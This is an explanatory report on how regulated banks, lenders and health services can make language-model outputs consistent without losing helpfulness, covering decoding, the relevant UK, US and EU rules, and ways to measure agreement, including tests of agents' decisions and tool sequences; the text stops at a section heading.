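# Output Consistency and Helpfulness in Regulated Uses of Language Models

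## What output consistency means and why regulated firms want it

Output consistency is the degree to which a system gives matching outputs where they ought to match. Banks and hospitals cared about it long before computers. Two branches of a bank, for example, should quote the same fee for the same loan. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made consistency harder to achieve because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Banks, insurers, hospitals and health apps still want to use these models with customers and patients, and they want answers they can defend later. The usual ways of making the answers match can also make them less helpful.

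### How a language model writes

A language model builds its answer one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model uses all the text so far (the instructions, the question and any answer already written) to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

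Suppose a bank's assistant has written "Repaying today", and suppose only three tokens could come next: "costs", "may" and "saves", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is its score and $T$ is the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. At a temperature of 1 the three exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "costs" gets 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%. Changing the temperature leaves the scores alone and reshapes the probabilities:

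| Temperature | "costs" | "may" | "saves" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

A sampling decoder picks a token at random according to these odds. At a temperature of 1, about one reply in eleven would continue with "saves". That word becomes part of the input for the next step, so the rest of the sentence will probably be about the interest the customer avoids, and the reply may mention the charge late or not at all. Many decoders first limit the choice to a fixed number of the most likely tokens (top-k) or to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set total (top-p).

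The alternative is greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest token every time. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so software that accepts that setting usually decodes greedily instead, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*. The text can still vary when other requests on the same server slightly shift the scores. Few chatbot users ever encounter that setting. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek, 2026) gives the temperature range in OpenAI's and Google's programming interfaces as 0 to 2, with a default of 1.

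A small chance of variation at each token compounds over a long answer. If a decoder has a 99% chance of picking the most likely token at each step, it will do so at every step of a 100-token answer only about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). Two answers generated this way would match word for word about 13% of the time.

### A mortgage and a new medicine

Two cases will serve as examples throughout. In one, a bank customer asks what it would cost to repay a mortgage early. Many fixed-rate loans carry a charge for this, and the basic charge is simple to calculate. *Early repayment charges*, a guide from the British lender Halifax, gives the example of a customer who owes £100,000 and pays a 5% charge, or £5,000, to clear the loan.

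An assistant can get the details of early repayment charges wrong. Halifax lets customers overpay up to 10% of the 1 January balance each year without a charge. It works out the charge on the day the money arrives, so if the customer's charge rate falls on 1 July, paying on 30 June costs more. If a customer clears the loan within six months of an overpayment, Halifax applies the rate to the balance six months earlier. Leaving ordinary instalments aside, someone with a 5% charge rate who owed £100,000, overpaid £10,000 in March and clears the remaining £90,000 in June is charged £5,000, not the £4,500 that the obvious calculation gives.

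In the other case, a patient who has just started ramipril, a common high blood pressure medicine, writes to a clinic about a new symptom. Britain's NHS says in *Side effects of ramipril*, last reviewed in December 2021, that more than 1 in 100 people get a dry cough. It advises patients to talk to their doctor if the cough carries on or keeps them awake, and to call 999 at once if their lips or tongue suddenly swell.

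Dizziness is harder because it has three levels of urgency. Feeling lightheaded on standing up is a common side effect, and the advice is to get up slowly. Dizziness with unusual paleness or bleeding calls for contacting a doctor or the 111 phone line straight away. Sudden, severe dizziness can be a sign of a serious allergic reaction, which again calls for 999. A patient who writes only "I've been dizzy since I started the tablets" has not given enough detail to tell which advice applies, so a good reply includes a follow-up question.

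### What can match, and across what

Research on language models has no agreed definition of consistency. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers often coin their own definitions, some of which contradict each other. The meaning of "reproducibility" also varies. Dalla Pria and colleagues use it for getting the same meaning when a question is reworded, while Suzuki's *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) uses it for getting the same bytes on another day or another machine. A claim that a system is "consistent" therefore tells readers little unless it specifies what was compared (the wording, the facts or the decision) and across what (runs, phrasings, users or time).

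Exact repeatability, the strictest kind of output consistency, means that the same input gives the same text, character for character, on every run. Factual consistency means that the figures, sources and claims match across runs, even if the wording differs. Many papers use that term for a different property, agreement with the truth or with a source document. Decision consistency means that the same case gets the same outcome, such as approve, refer or escalate.

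Two outputs can match in wording, facts or decisions without matching in all three. Suppose a customer owes £100,000 on a mortgage with a 5% early repayment charge. An assistant replies "Repaying in full today costs £5,000" on one run and "You would pay a £5,000 charge to clear the loan now" on another. The wording differs, but the fact is the same. A third run that replied "Repaying in full today costs £500" would differ from the first by only two characters, but it would be badly wrong. If the assistant also chose whether to pass the customer to a mortgage adviser, and did so on only one of the two £5,000 runs, the facts would still match but the decisions would not.

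Exact repeatability also doesn't show whether a model answers reworded questions the same way. "What's the fee to pay off my mortgage?" and "How much to clear the loan early?" are different inputs, and greedy decoding can produce different answers to them. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) therefore treats agreement across equivalent questions as a separate part of reliability and tests for it with deterministic decoding. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) explains that greedy decoding removes sampling noise, so any remaining disagreement between phrasings comes from the model itself. Consistency across users means that two customers with the same balance, rate and payment date get the same answer. Consistency across time means that a question asked today gets the same answer next month, even if the provider has updated the model.

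A consistent answer can still be wrong. An assistant that always multiplies the rate by the current balance will quote £4,500 to the customer who overpaid in March, which is £500 too low, and it can do so in identical words on every run. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error, where repeated samples all carry the same wrong meaning. Asking again is the natural check, but it doesn't reveal these errors.

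A wrong figure does the same harm however the lender produced it. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Ole was surprised by a mortgage early repayment charge*, a lender left a £1,500 charge off a statement, and its customer planned a house purchase around the incorrect figure. The Ombudsman, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, made the lender pay compensation for the distress, but the customer still had to pay the £1,500.

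### What a firm stands to lose

Helpfulness has three parts that a firm can lose while it tries to make its answers consistent. The most obvious is answer quality, meaning whether the reply is correct, complete and clear. The £4,500 quotation is a poor answer by this standard, and so would be a reply that recited the general rule on early repayment without giving a figure.

Adaptability means fitting the answer to the person's circumstances, language, reading level and needs. A customer considering a payment on 30 June needs to know about 1 July. Halifax offers a video service that gives Deaf customers who use British Sign Language the same information about a charge in a different form.

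Safety is the third, and in health it can outweigh the others. A reply that lists a swollen tongue under "common side effects" is dangerous even if it is clearly written. Too much caution can also make replies less safe, because patients may learn to ignore "call 999" if every message about a cough ends with it.

### Why firms want sameness, and where people need difference

A firm that sells loans or gives health advice has to answer for what it tells people. Under the FCA's *MCOB 7A.3 Early repayment disclosure*, a British conduct rule, a lender must state the cost of repaying early as a figure and be able to justify its assumptions. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Early repayment charges* includes complaints from customers who asked about paying off a loan and weren't told about the charge. In such disputes, the Ombudsman asks the lender to show its calculation. If a bank's assistant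 quoted £5,000 on Monday and £4,500 on Tuesday, with nothing changed in between, the bank would have to explain the difference, and randomness in how the model picks tokens would be a weak explanation.

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), who work on financial services at IBM, point out in *LLM Output Drift* that examiners may look at a decision months or years after the firm made it. They also describe a more everyday burden on analysts, who recheck inconsistent explanations by hand.

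Regulated firms also want consistency for testing. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how bank validators, who check models independently of the people who built them, try to replicate a model's output. To do this, they need a record of the decoding settings, and they may also need to check that the test and live systems agree. Suzuki adds that if outputs already vary, a difference that appears after someone edits a document or swaps a model might be ordinary variation, and the firm cannot tell which cases the change affected without many repeated runs.

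These reasons call for different kinds of consistency. To defend a quotation, a lender needs the right figure and a record of how it reached that figure, and the wording hardly matters. Tracing the effect of a change is much easier with exact repeatability. Khatchadourian and Franco go further, writing that regulators demand identical outputs, but the phrase they quote from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, is "consistent and traceable decision-making", which concerns decisions rather than outputs. Suzuki argues for byte-identical output as good engineering but says the rules for medical devices do not require it.

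Customers and patients often need different answers. Two people taking ramipril may report the same dry cough, but one may be pregnant. Ramipril is not recommended in pregnancy, according to the NHS's *Pregnancy, breastfeeding and fertility while taking ramipril*, so that patient should tell a doctor about the pregnancy regardless of the cough. The Financial Ombudsman Service also considers how a lender took account of the customer's personal situation, particularly money worries.

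The definition of output consistency includes the words "where they ought to match" because, as Novikova and colleagues note, apparent inconsistency may reflect a model adapting to its user. But a reply that differs because the patient is pregnant looks much like a reply that differs by chance. A firm can tell them apart only if it has decided beforehand which facts about a person should change the answer.

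### Four ways to make answers match

Deterministic decoding generates text so that the same input should always give the same output, usually by choosing the most likely token at every step. It does not make a model's answers more consistent when the same question is phrased differently.

A templated response is text that the firm has written or approved in advance and sends whole or with a few fields filled in, such as the balance, the rate and the resulting charge. Every user who receives it gets the same wording and the same facts, apart from those fields. Khatchadourian and Franco do this on a small scale in their client messages, where the compliance disclaimer has to match an approved text exactly. Something still has to pick the right template, and that choice can vary.

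With retrieval grounding, the system fetches passages from a chosen set of documents and tells the model to answer from them. The clinic's assistant would use the current ramipril leaflet instead of what the model learned in training. This mainly improves factual consistency across users and phrasings of a question, as long as the search returns the same passages, but the wording of the answers can still vary.

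Constrained generation limits the output to a fixed format or a list of permitted values, often by blocking disallowed tokens as the model writes. If the bank's software blocked "saves" in the earlier example, the decoder would redistribute its probability to the remaining words, and at a temperature of 1 "costs" would rise to 73.1% and "may" to 26.9%. The method improves decision consistency by ruling out outcomes that are not on the list, but the choice among permitted outcomes can still change from run to run. The list can also leave room for abstention, which means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, for lack of sufficient grounds. Suzuki's system for checking medical device documents has the labels "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" and "Cannot determine", and the third allows abstention. A symptom checker that offered only "routine" and "emergency" would have to put the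 dizzy patient's one-line message under one or the other.

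## Deciding which outputs must match

It is better to start with the rules than with a method, because a firm that picks its method first tends to demand the strictest kind of consistency everywhere to avoid explaining to a regulator why two answers differ. Khatchadourian and Franco link their test results to particular rules, but those rules give little support to their claim that regulators demand identical outputs. A few rules prescribe exact wording, mostly for warnings and notices. The others cover records, reasons, accuracy, fair treatment and stable performance, and a system can meet those requirements even if its wording changes from run to run.

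These documents also vary in legal force. Statutes and regulators' rules bind firms. Guidance shows how a regulator reads its own rules, and in one of the American documents below, the regulators promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

### British finance

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. It has no separate rules for AI and applies its existing ones, chiefly the Consumer Duty, in force since 2023. The Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. CMS's *FCA Review* lists the four outcomes firms must monitor: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the Duty will stay as it is after the Mills Review, the FCA's 2026 inquiry into AI in retail finance.

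None of the four outcomes requires two customers to read the same sentence, and consumer understanding often calls for different wording. Financial Institutions News reports that the FCA's examples of good practice include testing communications before and after launch to see what works best for different customer groups. The FCA's targeted support regime also lets firms design suggestions for groups of similar customers. Both would be pointless if firms had to send everyone identical text.

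The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, is guidance on existing rules. It describes good and poor practice drawn from the regulator's supervision and its AI testing schemes. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), it covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Firms would be unwise to ignore it, because Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA has found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 companies, and that lawyers expect supervision and enforcement to follow.

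A second page, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), followed on 24 November. It sets out what the regulator expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that build agentic products, which take actions as well as answer questions. Its emphasis is on communicating transparently with customers, as O'Hanlon reported in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026).

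Law firms' advice on meeting these expectations is mostly about evidence. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) advises firms to test AI outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm, and to document the tests. Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* adds that a firm should be able to show who owns the process, who approved it, and how the firm controls changes and watches for bias, errors and drift (a gradual change in performance).

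A duty to keep evidence of an answer doesn't require the system to be able to repeat it. Suppose a customer complains in 2028 that a bank's assistant quoted £4,500 for a £5,000 early repayment charge. The bank needs the stored reply to show what the customer read, along with the balance and date behind the figure and the version of the model and instructions in use that day. Asking the question again, even on a perfectly repeatable system, would show only what the system writes now, and the provider may have retired the model by then. Repeatability would still help engineers trace the error, but that doesn't make it a legal duty.

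MCOB 7A.3 is a binding rule that requires the charge to be a figure the lender can justify. Two customers with the same balance, charge rate, overpayment history and payment date should therefore get the same figure, however they phrase the question. Under the rule, the lender can choose the wording around the figure.

Some FCA rules do prescribe exact wording. The rules on advertising high-risk investments such as cryptoassets require a risk warning that begins "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all the money you invest". If a model paraphrases the warning, the advertisement breaks the rule even if the paraphrase is clearer.

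### American banks

Much of the belief that banks need repeatable outputs comes from how they manage model risk, the risk of loss from models that are wrong or misused. The main American guidance on model risk was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, until the three federal bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The 2025 paper by Bhattacharyya and colleagues on how validators try to replicate a language model's output predates the change.

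The new guidance leaves out generative AI, including language models, because the regulators consider it too new and fast-changing. It also leaves out simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software. If a bank built its mortgage assistant from a language model and a charge calculator, neither part would count as a "model" under the guidance.

The guidance does not require identical outputs, even from the statistical models it covers. Validation checks whether a model performs as expected, and it informs judgments about "acceptable performance ranges". The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They state that a bank will face no supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, but they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law.

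Generative AI is still subject to supervision even though the guidance leaves it out. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that a bank's general risk management still applies to it, and that the regulators plan to ask for public comment on how banks use it. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out many of the difficulties themselves in the meantime.

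One of the three regulators has since partly filled the gap. On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence", the term the OCC now uses for AI following an executive order. The framework is mainly about generative and agentic systems, and its scope includes customer service and credit decisions. The OCC lists serving customers "faster and more consistently" among the technology's benefits, which does not amount to requiring matching text.

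Under the framework, a bank should plan for variation. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may adapt its validation to a system's non-determinism (its tendency to give different outputs for the same input) and set its monitoring thresholds by the variability it expects. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. If the mortgage assistant left out the six-month rule on overpayments once in every thousand quotations, its average performance would look excellent, but a lender giving 10,000 quotations a month would misinform ten customers.

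The OCC suggests that banks rate their systems by the consequences of failure, the authority the systems have and the degree of human oversight, not by technical sophistication. It says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Banks should decide how consistent outputs must be in the same way, since a drafting assistant whose suggestions vary does little harm if a member of staff checks each one.

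The OCC's framework is a resource for examiners, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC plans to update it regularly. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have their own examination material. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reported in September that the agencies' umbrella group had published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

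### Refusing a loan and approving an advertisement

When a bank refuses a loan, its main legal obligation is Regulation B, a binding federal rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act that requires it to give reasons. Morrison Foerster notes that using AI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations. Better Markets, a campaign group, objects that the OCC framework overlooks the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The objection is fair about what examiners will look for, but the duty to give reasons does not come from the framework.

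A lender that refuses a consumer's application must generally give notice within 30 days. The notice must give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. Telling applicants that they fell short of the lender's internal standards, or failed to reach a qualifying score, isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The lender must generally keep the record for 25 months.

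Suppose a bank's scoring system turns down an applicant because of existing debts, and a language model writes the letter. On one run the model gives the reason as "excessive obligations in relation to income". On another it writes "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Regulation B's sample form lists these as two separate reasons, and only the first is true for this applicant. Both letters report the same decision, but the second violates Regulation B and could lead the applicant to seek a higher salary when paying down a credit card would have helped more.

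Letters need to match the record of the decision rather than each other, because two identical letters could both be wrong. If a letter matches the record, the lender can vary the phrasing as long as the reason stays specific.

The same notice must also tell applicants that federal law prohibits discrimination in lending. Regulation B supplies text for this statement, but the lender's version need only be "substantially similar" to it.

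American brokerage firms come closer to a duty of fixed wording because many of their messages to retail investors need approval. These firms must follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body. FINRA's Rule 2210 classes a written message that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days as a retail communication, which a qualified senior person must generally approve before use. The rule also requires communications to be fair and balanced. If a model rewrites an approved leaflet for each reader, it produces text that nobody has approved.

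Messages to 25 or fewer retail investors count as correspondence. Rule 3110 requires firms to supervise and review correspondence, but they generally do not have to approve each message in advance. A chatbot's one-off reply may fall into this category, while a stock answer that the bot gives to hundreds of people looks much more like a retail communication. FINRA reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A broker therefore has to determine how many people will see an answer before deciding how much its wording may vary.

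### Health software

In the United States, the first question for a health assistant is whether it counts as a medical device. A 2016 statute exempts decision support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as patient records or guidelines, and must give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

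The last condition requires the system to explain its suggestions. A hospital assistant that suggests changing a patient's ramipril dose has to show the blood pressure readings and the guideline behind the suggestion. Two runs can word the suggestion differently and both meet the condition, but a system that gave the same output every time without showing its reasons would fail. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reissued its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding.

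The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, so it would not apply when the clinic's assistant answers a patient who feels dizzy. Whether the assistant is a device would then depend on what its maker intends it to do, and the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for many low-risk tools. A maker who needs clearance must show that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

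In November 2024, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how makers of generative AI devices should evaluate them before sale, manage their risks and monitor them afterwards. The agency's background paper recognised that such a device may give different outputs for the same input. The committee, which cannot set requirements, discussed how to test devices with this property and did not suggest that makers must first remove it.

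### The European Union's duty of consistent performance

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the provision that looks most like a consistency requirement, and it covers parts of both finance and healthcare. High-risk AI systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The words "in those respects" limit the duty to keeping those three qualities steady. For example, a system that gets 95% of cases right in January should not slide to 80% by June, but the phrase does not require any two outputs to have the same text.

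A later paragraph fits this reading a little less well. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may occur within the system or its environment, and someone could argue that random variation between runs is such an inconsistency. That argument has some force when the variation changes a credit decision or a triage level, because at least one of the different results for the same case is probably wrong. When only the phrasing changes, accuracy is unaffected and the argument has almost no force.

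The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, setting prices and assessing risk in life and health insurance, and triaging patients in emergency healthcare. AI in medical devices can also be high-risk, depending on how the device is regulated. An assistant that only explains a mortgage charge is not on the list. The Act applies to British and American firms when they place a system on the EU market or when people in the EU use its output.

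Article 15 is binding law, but its start date has been in question. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the first date to as late as 2 December 2027 and the second to as late as 2 August 2028. A firm should take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act, because many older compliance guides still give August 2026.

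### Matching duties to outputs

A single reply can contain several kinds of output, so each output needs its own classification. When the bank's assistant answers a question about early repayment, it must give the same figure for the same account on the same day, but it can adapt the explanation to the reader. If the reply also advertises a high-risk investment, the warning must appear in the prescribed words. Fixing the wording of the whole reply because one sentence must stay the same would sacrifice adaptability without any legal benefit.

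Where the law sets no rule, the firm has to set its own standard. None of the texts discussed here requires a symptom checker to give the same triage level on every run. The European rules on emergency triage come closest, but they concern consistent accuracy. If a dizzy patient reports the same facts twice and is told first to call 999 and then to stand up slowly, at least one answer is wrong, and possibly dangerous. A clinic therefore has good reason to require decision consistency in triage without waiting for a regulator.

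Outputs that must be "the same next month" need to match only while the underlying facts and policy stay the same. A figure should change when the customer's balance changes, and medical advice should change when the evidence does. Providers can also update a model without the firm intending any change, so a firm that depends on a provider needs to recheck its important outputs after each update. In its October guidance, the FCA warns about overreliance on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

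| Output | What must match, and across what | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Early repayment charge | The figure and its assumptions, across runs, phrasings and customers with the same account facts and payment date | MCOB 7A.3 (binding FCA rule) |
| Risk warning for a high-risk investment | The prescribed wording, for every customer | FCA rules on advertising such investments (binding) |
| Advertisement to more than 25 US retail investors | The wording, against the approved text | FINRA Rule 2210 (binding on members) |
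| Decision on a loan application | The outcome, across runs and applicants with the same relevant facts, until the lending policy changes | Firm's own standard; EU AI Act Article 15 requires steady accuracy (binding once it applies) |
| Reason for refusing a loan | The stated reasons, against the factors the lender actually used; phrasing may vary | Regulation B (binding US rule) |
| Explanation of a product | The facts, across runs, phrasings and customers; wording and detail should suit the reader | Consumer Duty (binding FCA rules) |
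| Triage level | The outcome, across runs, phrasings and patients with the same relevant facts | Firm's own clinical standard; Article 15 requires steady accuracy in emergency triage (binding once it applies) |
| Symptom advice | The warning signs and what to do about them, across runs and phrasings; follow-up questions should vary with the patient | Firm's own clinical standard; FDA device requirements where the software is a device (binding) |

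## Measuring consistency and its cost

A firm can turn each row of that table into a test. It runs each case in a set through the system several times and counts how often the outputs match in the way the row requires, then switches on the new control and repeats the test with the same cases. The set should resemble the real workload but also include some deliberately difficult cases, such as a customer who overpaid in March, a patient on ramipril who mentions a pregnancy, and a few questions that the system should pass to a person. Only the control should change between the two rounds, so the firm needs to record the model version, instructions, decoding settings, source documents and the software that reads the answers.

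Reusing the same cases matters because some questions are much harder than others, and a new set might be easier. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, scored DeepSeek-R1's answers to the same 60 clinical questions with and without structured instructions. They compared the scores question by question and found significant gains in both safety and effectiveness with the instructions.

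When each answer is either right or wrong, the firm can learn about the control only from the cases that change. Suppose a template corrects 12 of 300 mortgage answers and makes 3 others wrong. If the template made no difference, each changed case would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 3 would occur only about 3.5% of the time. Someone should still read the three answers that became wrong.

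Running the old system twice with nothing changed gives a baseline. If its decisions differ between the two runs on 4% of cases, a 5% difference after adding the control is little evidence that the control changed anything.

### Four measures of agreement

The exact-match rate is the share of runs whose text is identical to a reference run. For a case $q$ with $k$ runs, where $y_{qi}$ is the text of run $i$ and the first run is the reference, it is

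$$E(q)=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=2}^{k}\mathbf{1}[y_{qi}=y_{q1}]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The sum skips the reference run because counting its match with itself would inflate the rate. For a prescribed risk warning, the reference should be the approved text, and the sum should then cover every run.

Normalized edit distance measures how far apart two texts are. The edit distance, $\mathrm{lev}(a,b)$, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and dividing by the longer text's length puts it on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1:

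$$D(a,b)=\frac{\mathrm{lev}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

Edit distance can badly mislead a lender. "Repaying in full today costs £5,000" has 35 characters, and deleting two of them changes the amount to £500, so the distance between the two versions is 2/35, or 0.06. The correct paraphrase, "You would pay a £5,000 charge to clear the loan now", is 16 characters longer than the original, which alone puts its distance at 0.31 or more. Edit distance is useful for detecting wording changes after a model update, but it is a poor guide to whether the content changed.

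Agreement on facts ignores the wording. Someone, or a program, lists the checkable claims in each reply, such as the charge, the date it applies to and the source. The score for two replies is the number of claims they share divided by the number of different claims in either:

$$F(a,b)=\frac{|C_a\cap C_b|}{|C_a\cup C_b|}$$

The two £5,000 replies score 1 against each other, and either one scores 0 against the £500 reply. If one reply gives the charge and warns that the rate falls on 1 July, and another gives only the charge, they score 1/2, so the measure also detects omissions. The firm has to decide beforehand how to treat rounding and units. It should report pairs of replies with no checkable claims separately, because for them the formula divides zero by zero.

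Case unanimity is the share of cases on which every run agrees. With $d_{qi}$ for the decision on run $i$ and $Q$ for the set of cases,

$$U=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}[d_{q1}=d_{q2}=\dots=d_{qk}]$$

A unanimity of 84% means that all the runs agreed on 84% of cases, not that 84% of runs agreed. A case fails if even one run differs.

### How many runs and how many cases

Unanimity falls as the number of runs rises, even if the system stays the same. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the example of a system that returns one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The chance that all $k$ runs agree is $0.9^k+0.1^k$, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. A buyer can therefore learn very little by comparing a three-run score with an eight-run score. The expected share of pairs of runs that agree doesn't depend on the number of runs,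 and here it is $0.9^2+0.1^2$, or 82%.

A perfect score on a few runs is also weak evidence. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a proportion, has a simple lower end when all $n$ runs match:

$$\frac{n}{n+z^2}$$

For a 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96, so sixteen matches in sixteen runs give a lower bound of 16/19.84, or about 81%. A system that matched only 81% of the time would still produce sixteen out of sixteen about 3% of the time, so this result doesn't comfortably rule it out.

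When failures are rare, a test may find none, but it still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% with $n=300$ gives a limit of just under 1%, and $3/n$ is a close approximation. A lender that sees no changed figures in 300 test cases could still be changing one quotation in a hundred. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

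These cases have to be independent. Thirty runs on each of ten customers count as only ten cases, and 300 rewordings of one question count as one. Extra runs show how much the output varies within a case, but finding the kinds of customer that the system handles badly takes more cases. Most of the testing budget should go on cases, with many runs reserved for the dangerous ones. If a symptom checker gets a particular emergency wrong one time in fifty, three runs have a 6% chance of catching the error, and it takes about 150 runs to have a 95% chance.

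### An agent's decision and the steps behind it

Some systems, called agents, look up records and take actions before they answer. Khatchadourian, whose earlier study with Franco measured drift in financial outputs, built the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH) to test them. The software reruns an agent on the same case and compares the final decision, the tools it called and the order of the calls.

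Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs on two sets of 50 invented cases. In compliance triage, the agent reviews a transaction alert using a sanctions check, a customer profile and a risk score, then chooses to escalate, dismiss or investigate. In data operations, it chooses whether to repair a faulty record automatically, escalate it or quarantine it. The table gives case unanimity for the decision and for the sequence of tools.

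| Model | Runs per case | Compliance: decision | Compliance: sequence | Data operations: decision | Data operations: sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 92% | 84% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68% | 66% | 94% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (44 cases) | 3 | 68% | 41% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 44% | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 (25 data cases) | 3 | 72% | 44% | 64% | 20% |
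| Granite 3.3 (called no tools) | 8 | 100% | 100% | – | – |

Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision on 84% of the data-operations cases but its tool sequence on only 26%. Some of that variation may be harmless. On the compliance cases, Sonnet always called the same set of tools and varied only their order or how often it called them. But on data operations, the set itself changed in 44% of cases. In one of these, a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first recorded a call to escalate the problem to a person. A bank that compared only decisions would count that case as perfectly consistent.

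The reverse also happened. On three compliance cases, GPT-OSS called the same tools in the same order every time and reached different decisions.

The 84% needs careful interpretation because it depends on how the test software read the model's answers. If the software couldn't find a decision in the text, it recorded the last label on the list, which was "investigate" for compliance and "quarantine" for data operations. The logs don't show when this happened. These defaults can turn several unreadable answers into agreement, or create a disagreement when one run out of three is unreadable. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a follow-up study, found that Sonnet's most common decision was "quarantine" on 49 of the 50 data-operations cases, although the intended answers were spread much more evenly. Either the model chose quarantine almost regardless of the case or the software often chose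 it instead, and both would make high agreement easy to get.

The table doesn't support a ranking of the models either, because their test conditions differed. GPT-OSS and Sonnet both score 84% on data-operations decisions, but GPT-OSS's score comes from eight runs and Sonnet's from three. The open models ran at a temperature of zero with a fixed random seed. The requests to the Claude models didn't set a temperature, although the logs recorded it as zero, so their results reflect the provider's default setting.

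In July 2026, Khatchadourian repeated the test with two newer models and stricter software that discarded unreadable answers. This time the software also recorded what the agent asked each tool and what came back. The summary measure was modal agreement, the share of a case's runs that give the most common result:

$$M(q)=\frac{\max_d n_{qd}}{k}$$

Here $n_{qd}$ is the number of runs on case $q$ that ended in decision $d$. A two-to-one split scores 67% on modal agreement and zero on unanimity, so Sonnet 4's 84% unanimity becomes 94.7% modal agreement on the same runs. Modal agreement on decisions was 95.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 94.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. On the full path of tools, inputs and results, it was 51.5% for Terra and 45.0% for Sonnet 5.

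Full-path agreement counts trivial differences, such as a reworded note to a colleague, but also differences that affect the evidence. In one case, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order on all three runs and always decided to escalate. Its search of past fixes found nothing on one run, but on the other two it used a different search phrase and found a record of 50 similar cases.

### Repeating a wrong verdict

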